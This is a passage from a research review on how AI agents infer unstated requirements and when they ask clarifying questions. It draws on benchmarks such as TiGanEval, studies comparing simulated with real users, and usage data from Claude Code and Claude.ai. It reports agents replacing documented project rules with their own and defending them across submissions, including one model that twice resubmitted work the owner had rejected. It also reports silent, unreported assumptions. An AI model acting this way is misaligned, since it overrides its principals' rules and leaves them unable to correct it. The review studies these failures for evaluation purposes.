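Liu and colleagues then published TiGanEval (October 2026), a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that the agent can discover from the code, the records or experiments. The first instruction states at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it states none. The agent can question a simulated owner, who knows only some of the relevant facts and replies "I do not know" to anything else. If the agent submits work that fails, the owner reports a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again, up to four submissions in total. A task counts as a success only if all five requirements hold.

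| Model | All requirements stated | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, by the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 83% | 19% | 45% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81% | 28% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81% | 25% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78% | 11% | 31% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75% | 22% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69% | 5% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64% | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 61% | 3% | 23% |

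When they had only the partial instruction, these models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower on their first submission. The scoring gives no credit for partial success, which makes the drop look larger. The share of requirements they met fell less, by 23 to 43 points.

The models relied heavily on the owner to point out problems. After the first submission, they fixed 37% to 59% of the reported problems in time for the next submission, but met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the owner reported a problem with them. None of the three models tested completed more tasks when required to investigate and write a plan before editing anything. They often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

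A developer could reward this kind of inference with ordinary tests, which can check that each order is charged once even if the instruction doesn't mention it. Liu and colleagues suggest using their method to generate training tasks, but they didn't train a model because of the cost, so there is no evidence yet of how much such a reward would help.

### When inference becomes a silent assumption

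TiGanEval tests inference only in projects where human reviewers checked that the evidence points to a single required behaviour, so a careful agent never has to choose between two reasonable readings. HIL-BENCH, by contrast, keeps only gaps that an agent can't fill from the files. Real projects contain both kinds of gap, and an agent may not know which kind it is facing.

Suppose the customer file sits beside an old script that removes duplicates by name and postal address. An agent could reasonably infer that this is the company's usual rule and apply it. But someone wrote the script for printing address labels, and this user wants to send one email per inbox. Although the agent reasoned from evidence, if it doesn't mention the rule, it has made a silent assumption, and the user is no better off than with a blind guess. The agent may also be less willing to drop this assumption than a guess,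 since it has a reason to believe it.

Signs of this stubbornness appear in TiGanEval. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and found that in 25 of them the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with its own, which it then defended across submissions. On one task, GPT-5.6-Sol initially met two of the five requirements. After the owner complained, it rechecked its own interpretation and twice resubmitted the same work. These projects contained enough evidence to determine the correct interpretation, so the agents had misread or ignored it. Agents would have even less to correct them where the evidence is ambiguous.

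In the payment case, the agent can combine inference with asking. It can learn from the logs that a retry may charge a customer twice, but some orders may have no record of whether the customer was charged. The shop could hold those orders until the bank confirms payment, or ship them and risk a loss. The choice depends on how much risk the owner will accept, which isn't in the logs, so the agent can explain the problem and ask the owner. If the owner is away, the agent can hold the doubtful orders, which is easy to reverse, and say that it has done so.

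A developer could encourage an agent to report its choice by adding the credit described above for declared readings and requiring the agent to cite evidence for its reading, such as the log entries that show the charge. A judge could then check that the entries exist and support the rule.

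## Do results with simulated users hold for real people?

Apart from CollabLLM's trial with 201 people, most of the experiments described so far used a simulated user. Li and colleagues, for example, trained CIGAsk with a single, unchanging user simulated by GPT-4o. A real person with a customer file might behave quite differently.

| A simulated user usually | The owner of the customer file might |
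|---|---|
| Knows the full specification | Not know that two customers share an email address |
| Answers at once | Be in a meeting until four |
| Never tires of questions | Answer the first question and ignore the third |
| Reveals exactly what the question asks for | Reply "just the obvious ones" |

A clarifying question is less worth asking when the user answers vaguely or takes a long time to reply. Some of the earlier tests include simulated users who reply vaguely or say "I do not know", but researchers chose how often they do so.

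### How simulated customers differ from real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people in the United States, collecting three conversations for each of 165 airline and shop tasks. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

The people wrote much less than the models. The people's messages had three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and contained a polite word such as "please" 15% of the time, compared with 49%. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. GPT-4o gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, wrote that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", later answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which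 order it was, and needed eight turns.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with the four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

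Part of the gap may come from people straying from their script. τ-bench checks whether the final database exactly matches the expected one, so the task fails if the person picks the wrong item, even if the agent did everything they asked. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check as successful. A multi-turn reward based on the same check would penalise many conversations that satisfied the customer.

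*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shop tasks. Changing the language model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. That is more than double the average gain that Deng and colleagues measured on similar tasks for the clarifier trained on information gain. Their comparison is still fair because they used the same simulated user in every condition, but the gain might be larger or smaller with a different user.

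Simulated users also made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so a developer can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Prompting a model to act more like a person can make its behavior less human overall. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back, its overall similarity to people fell from 71 to 65 out of 100. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11% on those tasks, but its rate of expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%.

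*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator trained to show 13 behaviours drawn from real conversations, including changing the goal partway through and refusing to cooperate when asked to clarify. The training reward also depends on whether the behaviour is natural and well timed. Even when each simulated conversation is believable, the overall mix can be wrong, for instance if every user is equally difficult. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares whole sets of simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones from 16 fields.

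### Training with less helpful users

A developer could also train the agent with simulated users who communicate badly. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this by randomly replacing sentences in the user's replies with the word "inaudible". The simulated user didn't know anything was missing, much like a person who thinks they have been clear. The tasks came from the shop part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and from ToolWOZ, which covers bookings for hotels, restaurants and trains. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-4B completed.

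| Training | τ²-bench: full replies | τ²-bench: 40% of sentences lost | ToolWOZ: full replies | ToolWOZ: 40% of sentences lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 32% | 77% | 69% |
| With full replies | 54% | 41% | 86% | 75% |
| With 40% of sentences lost | 47% | 39% | 86% | 75% |
| With 40% lost, tracking what is missing | 51% | 43% | 87% | 82% |

Ordinary training with incomplete replies prepared the agent for them no better than training with full replies. When Bao and colleagues warned the agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked five times as often after a lost sentence, but its success rate on ToolWOZ changed by less than two percentage points. Asking one question at the right moment recovered far more than asking every time something went missing. The agent was poor at finding that moment because it listed as missing about half of the details it had already received.

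STAGPO, the method in the last row, makes the agent write down before each action what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Training then compares attempts that reached the same situation, to credit the turn that handled the gap well. The gain on ToolWOZ was about seven percentage points. Three runs of one setting differed by as much as six points, so the smaller gain on τ²-bench may be chance. Bao and colleagues also tested only with simulated users, and real people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them rather than sentences at random.

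Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained with impatient simulated users and then tested the result on people. Their assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, asks questions before it writes a description for an image generator. For training, the researchers took detailed image descriptions, hid some of the details and rewarded the assistant for the share it recovered:

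reward = importance of the hidden details recovered / importance of all the hidden details

The assistant didn't know when the simulated user might stop answering, so it had a reason to ask about the most important details first. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, for example, the table matters more than the food.

In the test, 76 people tried to reproduce reference images over 456 sessions. They wrote their own requests and decided when to stop. Their images matched the references significantly better with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time. Together with CollabLLM's trial, this is the best evidence that training with simulated users can help real ones. However, people with a reference image know exactly what they want, and the assumption that users know this is one of the most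 likely to fail in ordinary work.

### Questions and misreadings in everyday use

Companies can also see how often their models ask real users for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and also more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reasons for stopping were

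- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

The 13% figure may understate how often Claude Code was resolving ambiguity, because a choice between approaches can also settle what the user wants. It is a share of stops, so it doesn't measure how often a vague request led to a question. When users interrupted Claude Code, 32% of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context or make a correction, and an earlier question might have prevented some of these.

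Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. Claude also classified the sessions itself. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same, but it doesn't describe the reward. These figures therefore can't be used to compare training methods.

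How much a question burdens users probably depends on their experience. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. A newcomer who is approving every step will see a question immediately, but an experienced user may have turned to other work, so the question may wait longer and then break their concentration.

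Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied how vague requests affect ordinary chatbot conversations. Anthropic used an automated tool to classify 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026, and gave the Stanford researchers only grouped results. Half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. In 42.0% of those, or about 21% of all conversations, the user made a vague request and the model then misread it. In another 18.8% of conversations with friction, the vague request alone was the main cause, so vague requests contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations.

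These figures suggest that Claude often had a chance to ask a useful question, but they don't show how often it made a silent assumption instead. The definition of friction also includes "clarification loops", so an exchange with too many questions could count as friction. The researchers tested each classification on ten public conversations and revised the instructions until the labels matched their own, which is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for the other conversations. They also had no data from Claude Code or other agents.

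In half of the conversations with friction, the user corrected the model or supplied missing information, and 62% of those conversations ended productively. Some users left the model to resolve the misunderstanding, for example by choosing "no preference" when it offered options. In 81.5% of all conversations, the user wrote in terse commands or bare requests, which is much closer to how Zhou and colleagues' human customers wrote than to how their simulated customers did.

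### How questions change the way people check a result

A question can also affect what the user does after answering it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant's help. Half of them answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences before each reply. Everyone received one reply that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement. In the smart lock task, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that suited their answer but took two weeks to arrive.

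| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average time evaluating it afterwards | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked the replies less. Some of this is reasonable, because their replies fitted the preferences they had just given, while the other group's replies reflected randomly chosen preferences. That may also explain some of the difference on faulty replies, since the other group could have rejected a faulty reply only because they disliked it. People who answered questions identified the fault in 30% of faulty replies, compared with 38% for the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

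A comparison within the group that answered questions is more convincing. These participants identified the fault 37% of the time when no question had covered the part of the plan containing it, but only 23% of the time when one had. A question about installation may have led people to assume that the assistant had handled installation properly. Similarly, a user who has told a model to match customers by email address might not check whether the function treats "Ana@" and "ana@" as different addresses.

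The earlier formula for when to ask leaves out this effect. Suppose 10% of finished functions contain some other bug that does 4 units of harm if nobody catches it, and that asking a question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to miss it. Asking then adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.13 × 4 ≈ 0.05. That is small compared with the 1.5 that a question was worth when the model was 70% sure and a mistake did the same harm. But it roughly cancels out the value of a question when the model is 99% sure, which is 0.01 × (1 + 4) = 0.05.

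### Which findings could set the cost of a question?

The most practical approach may be to compare asking and guessing by how much of the user's time each takes. Suppose a person needs 15 seconds to read and answer the question about duplicates, and five minutes to notice and correct a wrong function. If the model's guess has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, guessing takes 0.3 × 300 = 90 seconds of the user's time on average, so the question is worthwhile. If the question interrupts other work and takes two minutes of the user's time in all, guessing is better.

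The image experiment comes closest to providing such figures. Pranav M R and colleagues measured the time people spent, the number of questions and the quality of the result in the same sessions. When people chose to stop is also a rough measure of their patience. A developer could use data like these to set a penalty for questions about images, but not for questions from a coding agent that has been running for hours.

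User ratings could also help. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had asked too many questions and how much effort it took to answer them. A developer could compare these ratings with the number of questions to estimate how quickly the burden grows. But people playing a customer may be more patient than real customers waiting for a refund.

Zheng and colleagues' results can help estimate the harm from reduced checking, but not the time people spend answering questions, because they started timing only after the reply had arrived. They also screened their questions for relevance and asked only two per task. Earlier research that they review found that good questions improved people's searches and poor ones hindered them, so penalizing every question equally would be too crude.

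The other findings can't be used to set the penalty for asking a question. Anthropic's figures show how often Claude Code stopped to ask, but not how long users took to answer or whether they minded. The Claude.ai analysis is more useful for estimating how often vague requests go wrong, which affects the benefit of asking. Bao and colleagues chose the share of sentences to remove, so their results don't show how often real answers are incomplete.

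None of these studies measured how much more a fifth question annoys people than a first. A fixed penalty, such as the 0.1 per question in BACE's reward, treats the two as equally annoying. Companies with coding agents could test this by recording how long users take to respond to each question, whether they answer or dismiss it, and whether the answer changes the agent's work.
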